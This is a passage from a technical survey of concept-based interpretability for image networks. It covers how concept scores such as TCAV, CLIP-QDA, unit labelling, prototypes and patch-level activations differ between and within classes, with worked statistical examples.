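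They recommend spreading the random pictures over several runs and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues object in the *α-TCAV* paper that each run then has fewer pictures and a noisier vector, which pulls the average towards 0.5. Suppose an image's true sensitivity lies two standard errors above zero when all the pictures are in one run. The fitted sensitivity then has the right sign about 98% of the time. If the pictures are split into ten runs, the sign is right in only about 74% of runs, so the average for this image is around 0.74. Schnoor and colleagues would fit one vector to all the pictures and set the steepness α of their smooth curve to 1/τ for each image, where τ is the standard error of that image's sensitivity. For someone with no prior view about the sensitivity, the curve gives the probability that it is positive. A sensitivity of two standard errors then counts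 as 0.98 and one of a fifth of a standard error as 0.58.

As random pictures are added, the vector in Wenkmann and Garreau's setting converges to a limit that still depends on the particular concept pictures. A widely used collection has about 50 of these per concept. The limit also depends on where the random pictures come from, since μ₁ has the same weight as μ₂ in the mean of v. If the random pictures are mostly indoor scenes and the concept pictures for "striped" are outdoor photographs, the vector will partly represent being outdoors, so zebras will score high on it for their outdoor backgrounds as well as their stripes.

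Suppose a share q of the "striped" concept pictures show zebras, and let D be the mean activation of zebra images minus that of other images. If the random pictures resemble the other images, the difference-of-means vector v contains the term qD, so the class shift, v · D, contains q times the squared length of D. This contribution is positive whatever the remaining striped pictures look like, and it grows as training pushes the class means apart.

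Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues tested how much the choice of concept vector can change the results in the worst case. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they chose whether the sensitivities of three classes should be mostly positive or mostly negative, then searched for a vector that produced those signs. They shifted the sensitivities, and therefore the TCAV scores, without changing the network.

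## Observation: how concept scores differ between classes

A class shift is the difference between the average concept scores of two groups. The same shift can occur when the two groups' scores barely overlap or when they overlap almost completely. To distinguish these cases, researchers run a trained network on many images, sort the scores by group and compare the full distributions, without changing the network or the images.

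### CLIP scores as bell curves

Kazmierczak and colleagues based their classifier, CLIP-QDA, on the shape of one such histogram. They assembled 6,436 photographs of black or white cats, dogs and cars from two public collections, and used CLIP to score the cats and cars for the phrase "Pointy-eared". The histogram had two humps, with cars at lower scores and cats at higher scores, and each hump looked much like a bell curve.

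CLIP-QDA assumes that every class behaves this way on every concept. An image becomes a list z of CLIP scores, one per concept. Each class c has a list of mean scores, μ_c, and a covariance matrix, S_c. The normal distribution with this mean and covariance gives a density N(z; μ_c, S_c), which is high when z is typical of the class. If p_c is the share of training images that belong to class c, Bayes' rule turns the densities into probabilities:

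P(c | z) = p_c N(z; μ_c, S_c) / Σ_k p_k N(z; μ_k, S_k)

Suppose there is only one concept, "Pointy-eared", and that cats average 0.26 on it and cars 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both classes. If cats and cars are equally common, an image that scores 0.25 has a 95% chance of being a cat, and one that scores 0.23 is equally likely to be either. These numbers are invented, but the real classifier does the same calculation with many concepts at once. Training it consists of computing the means, the covariances and the share of images in each class.

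The accuracies below are for test images from four collections. LaBo is another bottleneck model that works with CLIP. The last classifier picks the class whose description best matches the image.

| Classifier | PASCAL-Part | MIT Indoor Scenes | MonuMAI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-QDA | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Linear layer on CLIP scores | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LaBo | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
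| CLIP without further training | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| *Number of concepts* | *80* | *25* | *20* | *5,000* |

Three older bottleneck models, which need images with concept labels, scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on PASCAL-Part and between 0.90 and 0.98 on MonuMAI, a dataset of monument images. So with a short list of concepts, the class statistics of the concept scores are enough to classify images about as well as competing methods do. This works only if concept scores differ consistently between classes. But the classifier uses all the concept scores together, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single concept separates the classes well.

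On ImageNet, CLIP-QDA did worse than CLIP without any further training. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian assumption, which they tested on the "aeroplane" images of PASCAL-Part with Q-Q plots, which compare the observed scores with those expected from a normal distribution. The fit was worse for concepts that have little to do with aeroplanes, such as "Furry" and "Equine". "Multi-doored" posed a different problem, because a photograph of an aeroplane may show several doors, one or none, so the scores within a single class can have more than one peak. The fit also got worse as the number of random concepts rose from 10 to 15 and 20. In a separate test on PASCAL-Part, CLIP-QDA did better than the linear layer with a short list of concepts but worse with a long one.

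The drop in accuracy on ImageNet may simply be due to having too few images per class to estimate the covariance matrices well. With 5,000 concepts, each class's matrix has about 12.5 million distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. The estimate would be poor even if every score were normally distributed. With 25 concepts, each matrix has only 325 distinct entries. The Q-Q plots are therefore better evidence against the Gaussian assumption than the drop in accuracy is.

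The bell curves of one image-text model are also a poor guide to the scores of another. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the highest scores per image for CLIP and three similar models, SigLIP, SAIL and FLAIR, on 100 ImageNet classes. The scores differed greatly in scale and spread. SAIL's scores had the widest range, and it gave high scores to random strings of letters as well as to relevant concepts. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the concept is in the image, and scores are informative only when compared between groups of images.

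### Rank tests on single units

Scores from inside a classifier are often far from bell-shaped. Many units pass their output through ReLU, so their output is exactly zero for a large share of the images. The Mann-Whitney test suits such data because it uses only the order of the values. It ranks the images of both groups together by activation and tests whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain.

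*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used this test to check names that a program had proposed for single units. The network, a ResNet50V2, sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers, and its last hidden layer had 64 units. For each unit, the program took the images that activated the unit to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. It then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the first set and not the second. For one unit, it found "cross walk".

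The researchers tested each unit's name on new pictures from a Google Images search for that label. They used 80% of the results for a first check and kept the rest for the statistics. The "cross walk" unit had a mean activation of 4.17 (median 4.13) on the 47 remaining cross-walk pictures and 0.67 (median 0.00) on the pictures from all the other searches. The difference was significant (z = −8.92, p < 0.00001), with the minus sign meaning that the other pictures ranked lower. Of the 20 units that had passed the first check, 19 showed a significant difference. The exception was "building", with means of 2.08 and 1.81.

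Yet the "cross walk" unit also fired for 28.94% of the other pictures. Dalal and colleagues describe firing as reaching 80% of the unit's maximum, but the 28.94% can't be based on that threshold. If it were, the same table would imply that 91% of the cross-walk pictures reached 80% of the maximum of 10.90, and their mean activation would be about 8 or more instead of 4.17. A follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, shows that the figure includes any activation above zero. It reports that 28.2% of the other pictures had activations above zero, 6.8% had activations above a fifth of the maximum, and 1.5% had activations above two fifths.

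Raising the threshold to two fifths of 10.90, or 4.36, would also exclude more than half of the cross-walk pictures, because their median was only 4.13. Requiring several units to fire together worked better. One of the units labelled "skyscraper" fired for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of the others, whereas a group of four related units fired together for 81% of skyscraper pictures and 13% of the others.

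How reliably the unit's activation indicates a cross walk depends on how common cross walks are. In the test, 43 of the 47 cross-walk pictures activated the unit, but so did about 190 of the roughly 670 others, so fewer than one in five of the activating pictures came from the "cross walk" search. The proportion of activating pictures that showed a cross walk was probably higher, because some of the others came from searches such as "road, car" and may well have shown one.

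The test split the pictures by concept, so these groups don't always match the classes. "Cross walk" was a concept but not one of the ten scenes, while "skyscraper" was both. For the same "skyscraper" unit, the means were 3.97 and 1.28 (z = −7.74), so in this case the class itself shows a clear shift.

### Tiny p-values and heavy overlap

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, applied the same procedure to 64 units of another network, an InceptionV3 that classified scenes from SUN2012. They mainly wanted to know whether generated images activate the units differently from real ones, but they first had to establish what the units respond to. For 24 of the 25 labelled units they report, images matching the unit's label ranked significantly higher than other images.

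For the "bathtub" unit, the two groups were almost completely separate, with medians of 4.79 and 0.05. They overlapped much more for the "car" unit, with medians of 1.84 and 0.81 and means of 1.86 and 1.37. The "car" unit also fired for 66% of the pictures from other searches. Despite this overlap, its p-value was only 0.006.

A p-value measures how hard it would be to get such a ranking by chance if the two groups had the same distribution. With enough pictures, even a slight difference becomes very unlikely to be chance. The AUC measures the separation itself, and the two are closely related. With n₁ pictures in one group and n₂ in the other, and leaving aside a correction for ties,

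size of z = |AUC − 0.5| × √(12 n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂ + 1))

The percentages in the study by Sen Sarma and colleagues fit 20 labelled pictures and 1,260 others per unit, which makes the square root about 15.4. The AUCs in the table follow from this and the reported z-scores:

| Unit's label | Mean, labelled / other | Median, labelled / other | Fires for other pictures | z | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
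| bathtub | 4.69 / 0.75 | 4.79 / 0.05 | 52% | −7.23 | 0.97 |
| snowy mountain | 6.12 / 1.04 | 7.05 / 0.25 | 54% | −6.57 | 0.93 |
| cars | 1.15 / 0.50 | 1.40 / 0.00 | 44% | −4.25 | 0.78 |
| car | 1.86 / 1.37 | 1.84 / 0.81 | 66% | −2.68 | 0.67 |
| skyscraper | 2.05 / 1.46 | 1.21 / 1.03 | 70% | −1.40 | 0.59 |

For the "car" unit, a random picture from another search outranks a random car picture about one time in three. With ten times as many pictures and the same AUC, z would have been about −8.5 and p below 10⁻¹⁶, but the overlap would have been the same. By the same formula, the "cross walk" unit has an AUC of about 0.89. Its z-score is larger than that of the "bathtub" unit, although it separates its pictures less well, because there were 47 cross-walk pictures and only 20 bathtub pictures.

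The share of other pictures that activate a unit is also a poor guide to how well the unit separates its concept from them. The "bathtub" unit fired for more of them than the "cars" unit did, but mostly very weakly, so few scored higher than the pictures of bathtubs.

### Choosing a label by its AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* presents INVERT, which chooses a neuron's label by how well its activations separate images with and without a concept, measured by AUC. The Mann-Whitney test uses the same pairwise comparisons, so one ranking gives both the size of the separation and a p-value. The candidate labels are the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 473 broader categories such as "truck", and combinations of these with AND, OR and NOT.

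One test of INVERT used the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's class was already known. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, compared with about 19% for an older method that relies on object outlines.

A hidden unit usually has no single correct label. One unit of a ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", a label that covers 0.3% of the images. When labels had to cover at least 1% of the images, the best one was a combination related to public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82. Across four networks, the highest AUCs were typically for a single narrow class.

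The p-value is much less useful here. INVERT used 50,000 validation images, 50 from each class, and for a group of 50 an AUC of 0.58 is already significant at the 5% level. If 1,473 labels were all unrelated to a unit, about 74 would still pass at that level by chance, and the search reports the best one. This is a problem for a label that is merely significant, but much less so for one with an AUC of 0.96.

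The label INVERT gives a unit also depends on which candidate concepts are available. INVERT first labelled another ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, although neither the unit nor its higher scores for chameleons had changed.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that this kind of error is built into the measure. They took labels that fitted a unit, deleted half of the positive ones at random and checked whether each of 18 measures gave a lower score, as it should. The correlation between label and activation fell for 99% of the units. INVERT's AUC fell noticeably for only 53%, and the difference between the mean activations for only 60%. This happens because most concepts are rare. The images that lose their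 label join a huge group of unlabelled images and hardly change its average or its ranking, while the images that keep the label score as high as before.

The difference between mean activations has the same formula as the class shift, with a concept label in place of the class. A large shift for zebras could therefore come from a unit that responds only to zebras, or from one that also responds to tigers and deckchairs, as long as tigers and deckchairs are a small part of the comparison group. Checking the other classes one by one would distinguish the two units. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation and four other measures that passed both this test and the reverse test, in which they added false labels.

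### Comparing whole activation profiles

A further design leaves named concepts aside and compares all the activations of a layer at once. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, took the layer just before the final classifier in two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 activations in this layer and a MobileNetV2 with 1,280. For each class they averaged the activations of 100 images and divided by the total, so that the numbers added up to 1. They call this profile Q the class's blueprint. A single image's activations, divided by their own total, give a profile P, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it departs from the blueprint:

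D(P‖Q) = Σ_j P_j log(P_j / Q_j)

The divergence is zero when the two profiles are identical. If an image has 60%, 30% and 10% of its activation in three units, and the blueprint has 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. Doubling every unit's activation would not change the image's profile, so the divergence depends on the pattern of the activations but not their overall strength.

In both networks, pictures of cats, dogs and cars were closest on average to the blueprint of their own class. The cat and dog blueprints were the most alike, and the cat and car blueprints were the least alike. The researchers then tried two subjects that are not ImageNet classes: microscope images and rangoli, the South Asian floor decorations. Profiles varied much more between pictures of the same subject than they had for cats, dogs and cars. The networks' predictions were also more scattered. The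 five most common predicted classes covered 37% to 63% of the pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars.

The last two comparisons were within a class. Pictures of Turkish roads were further from a blueprint of Indian roads than other pictures of Indian roads were, but pictures of standing cats were no further from a blueprint of sleeping cats than other pictures of sleeping cats were. Ponde and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training does not reward a network for separating cats by pose, whereas roads in the two countries differ in vegetation, vehicles and markings, which the network may detect anyway.

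The sources of the pictures could also explain the results. The Indian and Turkish roads came from two different collections, so the cameras and image quality may have differed too, while all the sleeping and standing cats came from the same collection. The cat result is also weaker than it may look, because the divergence adds up contributions from more than a thousand units, and ordinary variation between cats could hide a small but consistent difference in a few of them. A concept vector for "sleeping" might still separate the two groups. The researchers call their findings indicative, given 100 images per class and only two image networks.

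If two blueprints differ, the mean activations of the classes differ too, so at least one concept vector must show a class shift, but the divergence doesn't identify which one. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a profile with named concepts. At every layer, a small classifier estimates the probability that a concept is present, and the method averages these probabilities over the images of a class. The averages show at which layers a class differs on "striped", but not how the probabilities are distributed across its images. An average of 0.5 could mean that every image had a probability near 0.5, or that half had a probability near 1 and the rest near 0. Such differences within a class, including the few very high scores in the tail that Goldberg and colleagues study, need to be examined separately.

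### What a difference between classes leaves open

Comparing concept scores between classes can show whether a score is associated with a class in a given set of images, how strong the association is, and whether the whole distribution shifts or only part of it, but it can't explain why the association exists.

*ConceptScope* gives an example from ImageNet's "freight car" class, where railroad tracks and colourful graffiti often have high scores. Masking the parts of a picture that activated "freight train" lowered the picture's similarity to the class from 0.25 to 0.20, while masking the tracks or the graffiti made almost no difference. This similarity isn't a classifier's logit, but the average scores wouldn't have shown which of the three concepts affected it.

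Concept scores may differ between classes for reasons other than the concepts they are named after. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines how much information about a bird's species is contained in the concept scores of bottleneck models for bird photographs. With a ResNet50, most of this information came from the wider image rather than the small patch that a local feature would cover. Training on the species labels also pushed the scores towards features that help distinguish species but that the concept labels do not support.

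CLIP-QDA is the best case for inferring the causes of a classifier's decisions from differences between classes, because the classifier consists of the class statistics. When Kazmierczak and colleagues built it using only images of black cats and white cars, "Black" and "White" were among the concepts that differed most between the two classes. When they used images of cats and cars in both colours, "Black" ranked only fifteenth. CLIP was the same in both cases, and only the selection of images had changed. The classifier built from black cats and white cars classified a white cat as a car, so the colour difference did affect its decisions.

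But even here, the size of a difference doesn't determine its effect. If two classes have mean scores μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance S, the classifier weights the scores by S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), as the Fisher discriminant does. So when stripes and grass are correlated, as in the earlier example, zebras can score clearly higher on "grassy" even though the classifier gives that score no weight.

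## Observation: how concept scores vary within a class

Concept scores within a class often don't cluster around their mean, so the mean doesn't describe a typical image. For example, some zebra photographs are taken in open grassland and others in bare zoo enclosures. Grass may also fill most of a photograph or appear only in a few patches in a corner. Both kinds of variation can make the class shift small, or even zero, for a concept that the network relies on.

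### Two sub-groups that cancel out

Suppose that half of the zebra images show grassland and average 2 on "grassy", while the other half show enclosures and average −2. All other images average 0. The scores in each of the three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Images | Mean score | Standard deviation | AUC against other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras on grassland | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
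| Zebras in enclosures | −2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| All zebras | 0 | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| Other images | 0 | 1 | |

The class shift is zero. The AUC doesn't help either, because 0.92 and 0.08 average out to 0.5.

If the zebra logit is the square of this score, both plenty of grass and a marked lack of grass count towards "zebra". The logit then averages 5 for zebras (2² + 1²) and 1 for other images, so the network separates the classes using only "grassy". The sensitivity is twice the score, so it is positive for nearly all grassland zebras and negative for nearly all zebras in enclosures. The TCAV score is therefore 0.5, which normally suggests that a concept has no consistent effect. Of the figures discussed so far, only the standard deviation indicates that the network uses the concept.

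A squared score is artificial, although a network could do something similar with two ReLU units, one for grass and one for bare ground. Partial cancellation can occur without a squared score or paired units. If 75% of the zebras were on grassland, the class shift would be 1, which doesn't match the shift in either group.

### Sub-groups in trained networks

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) investigated whether real networks split concepts in this way by fitting a separate concept vector to each image. They started from photographs in which people had outlined an object such as a car. For each photograph, they searched for the weighted sum of a layer's channels that best reproduced the outline, and used the weights as that image's vector. They then studied how the vectors were distributed in six networks, including classifiers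 and object detectors.

The vectors for "car" fell into groups for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. In one detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Mikriukov and colleagues report that fitting one vector to as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller sub-groups.

Hierarchical clustering, one of their two methods, divides any collection into groups, and the researchers chose by hand where to split the cars, so the groups call for some caution. There is better evidence in how each group's average vector performed on photographs, where it picked out cars at the corresponding distance. Each vector also separates a car from its own background, so a group may partly reflect the setting.

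An earlier proposal, *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé, 2022), represents a concept by a region of activation space instead of a single direction. The region has a curved boundary and can include several separate clusters of examples, so a zebra and a striped cushion could both count as striped even if their activations lay in quite different directions.

### Typical ways of reaching a decision

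A class may also have sub-groups because the network recognises its members in different ways. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, look for these with a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). PCX treats each unit of a layer as a concept, and describes an image by how much each unit contributed to the class's logit. This contribution is the unit's relevance. The simplest version multiplies the activation of unit j by the gradient of the logit g_k:

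r_j(x) = h_j(x) × ∂g_k/∂h_j

Relevance is a concept score multiplied by a sensitivity. In the earlier example of a logit that depends only on stripes, a photograph with both stripes and grass has high activations for both, but the relevance of grass is zero. To compute relevance, Dreyer and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit back through the layers and divides it among the units in proportion to their contributions.

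PCX collects the relevance vectors of a class's training images and fits a Gaussian mixture to them:

p_k(r) = Σ_i λ_i N(r; μ_i, S_i)

Each component i has its own mean μ_i, covariance S_i and share λ_i, and the shares add up to 1. The analyst chooses the number of components, whereas CLIP-QDA fits a single Gaussian to each class. Each component represents a typical way of reaching the decision. Its mean is called a prototype, and the closest training image illustrates it. For example, one prototype for "flamingo" represents birds standing in water.

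The difference r − μ_i between a new image and its prototype shows which units contributed more or less than usual. In one flamingo photograph, for example, water contributed more than in the prototype and the colour red contributed less. The logarithm of p_k(r) measures how usual the whole combination of contributions is, and a low value indicates an outlier.

The number of components affects which scores count as typical. If we fit one component, a single bell curve, to the "grassy" scores of all the zebras above, the most typical score is 0. If we fit two, the density at 0 is only 0.05, compared with 0.20 at 2.

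For a test with known sub-groups, Dreyer and colleagues took eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as cats or snakes, and fitted one component to each. They assigned new images to the most likely component, and also checked whether a low likelihood flagged images from five other classes of the same family. Each cell gives the results for a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0, in that order:

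| Description of the image | Assigned to the right class | AUC for detecting outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP) | 56%, 67%, 71% | 0.71, 0.79, 0.83 |
| Relevance (activation × gradient) | 56%, 66%, 51% | 0.70, 0.78, 0.73 |
| Highest activation of each unit | 28%, 40%, 36% | 0.54, 0.58, 0.57 |
| Mean activation of each unit | 25%, 42%, 36% | 0.56, 0.61, 0.60 |

Guessing would give 12.5% in the first column of results. Relevance clearly beats activation, but part of its lead probably comes from being computed for one class's logit, which makes it reflect that class's weights as well as the image. The test is also easier than the real task, because its sub-groups were classes that the networks had learned to tell apart, whereas nobody trains a network to separate zebras on grassland from zebras in enclosures.

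In another comparison, the researchers switched off units in order of their importance to the nearest prototype. The logit fell only slightly more when they ranked the units by relevance than when they ranked them by activation. Relevance therefore seems much better than activation for sorting images, but only a little better for finding the units that matter most to the output.

PCX also did well at detecting images that don't belong to any of a network's classes. With networks trained on 200 bird species, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the network's own confidence and 0.81 for an older method that models activations with bell curves. But for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a method called Energy was slightly better on average.

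Covariances are hard to estimate well from few images. K-means clustering, which doesn't use them, assigned images almost as well as the mixture did (56%, 63% and 67%), so estimating covariances may not be worthwhile when data are scarce.

#### What the prototypes revealed about the data

Several prototypes revealed problems in ImageNet. The class "tiger cat" had a prototype of tigers, and "passenger car" had one of buses, apparently because the class names are confusing. The most characteristic concept in the prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark that covers the whole picture. The outliers of this class included a cluster of images of cats sitting in cartons, for which the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". When the mixture had more components, these images got their own prototype.

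Likelihood therefore measures how common a way of reaching a decision is, even if it is a bad way. A picture with the watermark would count as a typical carton by this measure. Similarly, a blurry picture from an unrelated collection passed as a typical "Windsor tie", because many training images of ties had low resolution and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class.

### A few patches with very high scores

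Scores vary within single images too. In a vision transformer, each patch has its own concept score. Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores of patches that people had labelled as showing a concept against those of patches from images without it, and the two sets mostly overlapped. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches with the dog scored fairly high on both "person" and "animal".

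The scores of patches with and without a concept separated in the upper tail. Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold that only 2% of patches without the concept exceeded, then measured the share of patches with the concept that exceeded it. On the OpenSurfaces collection, this share rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle layers at around 40%, averaged across concepts. The other 60% or so had scores that were also common among patches without the concept. Still, most images with the concept had at least one patch above the threshold.

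An image of 256 patches without the concept will also have about five above the threshold on average, so that last finding is weaker than it sounds. A useful detector needs a higher threshold. The researchers chose one for each concept using separate validation images, and counted the concept as present if any patch exceeded it. They call these patches SuperActivators.

The results below are for a version of the language model Llama that also accepts images. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concept images that are detected, and its maximum is 1.

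| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest patch score | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Mean patch score | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Score of the whole-image token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold was high enough to exclude all but the top-scoring 5–10% of patches that showed the concept. Lower thresholds included more of these patches, but also too many without the concept. With scores from sparse autoencoders, however, results were similar across a range of thresholds, perhaps because their training already pushes most scores to zero.

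The choice between mean and maximum can greatly affect a class shift. Suppose an image has 256 patches whose scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a tuft of grass raises ten of those scores by 5 each. The mean rises by only about 0.2, which ordinary differences between photographs could easily hide, while the maximum rises from about 2.8 to about 6.5. If zebra photographs often contain such tufts and other photographs don't, the class shift on "grassy" will be far easier to see with the maximum.

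#### How attention could stretch the tail

Goldberg and colleagues trace the tail to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let each patch take in information from the others. They consider a head that gives more weight to patches with a high concept score and writes what it collects back along the same concept vector. If s_i is the score of patch i, the head changes it to

s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

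where the weights α_ij are proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j) and add up to 1 for each patch i. The constants γ and λ describe how strongly the head reads and writes the concept. Take 100 patches and set both constants to 1:

| Patches | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 98 background patches | 0 | 0.03 |
| One patch | 1 | 1.16 |
| One patch | 2 | 2.73 |

Both gaps start at 1. The lower gap grows by 13% and the upper gap by 57%, because the highest-scoring patch puts more attention weight on high-scoring patches, including itself, than the other patches do.

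In general, the gap between two patches' scores grows by the factor 1 + λγV, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the gap. Gaps between high scores grow faster than gaps between lower ones as long as the attention-weighted scores are skewed towards high values. With enough layers, attention would settle on the most extreme patches, all patches with positive scores would receive nearly the same addition, and their relative differences would shrink. Real transformers seem to have too few layers for this to happen. The theory explains how an existing skew grows, but not where the skew comes from.

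The researchers found heads of this kind for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six per concept. They then switched heads off and measured the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middle of the distribution. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, the gap shrank more when they switched off the most closely aligned heads first than when they switched heads off in random order. This is good evidence that the heads help produce the tail, but the researchers measured only the scores, so the result doesn't show whether the tail affects a model's output.

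The results come from CLIP, Llama and a text-embedding model, which are general transformers without a fixed list of classes, rather than from ordinary image classifiers. The pattern appeared in text as well as in images. A vision transformer trained to classify has the same kind of attention heads and may well develop the same tail. Convolutional networks such as ResNet have no attention heads, so this explanation doesn't apply to them, even if their scores are distributed in the same way.

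### Target, context and bias concepts

Besides sub-groups and tails, an analyst may want to know which of a class's concepts belong to the object itself. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on a beach, and 15% are underwater. *ConceptScope* would call the shell a target concept because it helps identify the turtle. Beach and underwater scenes are context concepts, and the beach is also a bias concept because it is so common in the class.

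The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's patch activations. The researchers kept the 3,103 of its 32,768 entries that looked interpretable. An image's score on a concept is the concept's average activation over the image's patches, so a small object raises the score only a little. However, many of the autoencoder's activations are zero, and these add no noise to the average.

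To separate target from context, the method masks parts of each image. Let P(x) be CLIP's similarity between image x and the name of the class. For each concept, the method averages two ratios over the class's images:

necessity N = average of P(x) / P(x with the concept masked)

sufficiency S = average of P(x with only the concept visible) / P(x)

The alignment score is A = (N + S)/2. In the earlier freight-car example, masking the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only the train raised it to 0.27. This gives an N of 1.25, an S of 1.08 and an A of about 1.17. Across several datasets, the alignment score averaged 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts.

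A concept is a target if its alignment score is at least α standard deviations above the average for the class's concepts. The best value of α was 0 on average and 1 for ImageNet. The remaining concepts are context concepts. A concept's strength is its mean score over the class. A context concept is a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the average strength of the class's context concepts.

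The last rule compares concepts only within one class. Suppose that "blurred background" has a strength of 0.09 in every class, while most context concepts have about 0.01. The rule would flag it as a bias of every class, although its class shift is zero. The researchers discard entries with an average above 0.1 across all of ImageNet, which removes the most extreme cases but would keep "blurred background". A bias concept in this sense is therefore prominent in the class's images, but only a comparison with other classes can show whether it is also distinctive.

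#### How well the categories hold up

The researchers first checked whether the scores track labelled attributes. Across six datasets, the average F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two methods based on generated captions. F1 was highest for objects (0.83) and lowest for facial emotions (0.55). The masks were less precise, scoring 0.40 out of a possible 1 on ADE20K, a dataset with outlined objects, compared with 0.30 for the better of the two caption models' attention maps.

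Other tests used datasets with planted biases. In one, each class of training images had its own typical background, such as rocks for mammals, and the task was to retrieve ten test images with a given background. *ConceptScope* was right for 73–74% of the images, depending on the strength of the bias, compared with 60–67% for the best competing method. On two easier datasets, *ConceptScope* and two competing methods made no mistakes.

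Because the alignment score depends on CLIP, it could inherit CLIP's biases. The researchers pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds and found that CLIP was biased toward the ocean, with a similarity of 0.281 against 0.252 for the forest. But "seabird" had an alignment score of at least 1.05 on both backgrounds, and neither "ocean" nor "forest" exceeded 0.88. Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also agreed closely on the categories. The categories therefore seem robust to the choice of CLIP model, but they still reflect what CLIP associates with the name "albatross", and another classifier may rely on the ocean.

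One experiment did involve other classifiers. The researchers divided each class's test images into four groups, according to whether their target and bias scores were above or below the class's training average, and measured the accuracy of 34 networks trained on ImageNet. The groups ranked in the same order on ordinary photographs and on sketches:

| Rank by accuracy | Target score | Bias score |
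|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High |
| 2 | High | Low |
| 3 | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | Low |

The networks classified images with only a high target score more accurately than images with only a high bias score, so the target concepts made the larger difference. But whether the target score was high or low, accuracy was higher when the bias score was high. We would expect this if the networks used the beach to recognise turtles. Because the researchers selected images and did not edit them, it would also happen if turtles were easier to see on beaches than underwater.

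## Checks against labelled concepts: does the score measure the concept?

A class shift on "grassy" is evidence about grass only if the score measures grass. Where people have labelled which images show the concept, researchers can compare the scores with those labels. Good agreement isn't enough, though, because grass usually appears with sky, daylight and animals. A score that responds to those will match the labels on most photographs and will still be higher for zebras. The most useful images show grass without these things, or these things without grass, but ordinary collections contain few of them.

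### Accurate vectors that miss their concept

Analysts usually judge a concept vector by its accuracy, the share of new images it correctly sorts into those with and without the concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tests how reliable this measure is by building vectors for a concept from images that don't contain it.

The researchers used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as "horse". For horses, they first trained an ordinary linear classifier to separate 50 images with a horse from 50 without. They then ran it on more horse-free images until it mistook 50 of them for horses, and trained a new classifier to separate these false alarms from other horse-free images. Averaged over the 148 concepts, classifiers trained on false alarms sorted 74% of test images correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

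We can therefore learn little from an accuracy in the seventies about whether a vector points towards horses or towards stables and meadows. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary concept vectors rely heavily on such accompanying features. In their results, the ordinary vector and the false-alarm vector for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.62, whereas the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of only 0.44. This is weaker evidence, because the ordinary classifier selected the false alarms. If we collected images that score high on any direction, even a random one, and trained a classifier to recognise them, the new vector would resemble the original direction. Some false alarms may also look like the concept, as a donkey looks like a horse, and a vector that responds to donkeys has picked up something about horses.

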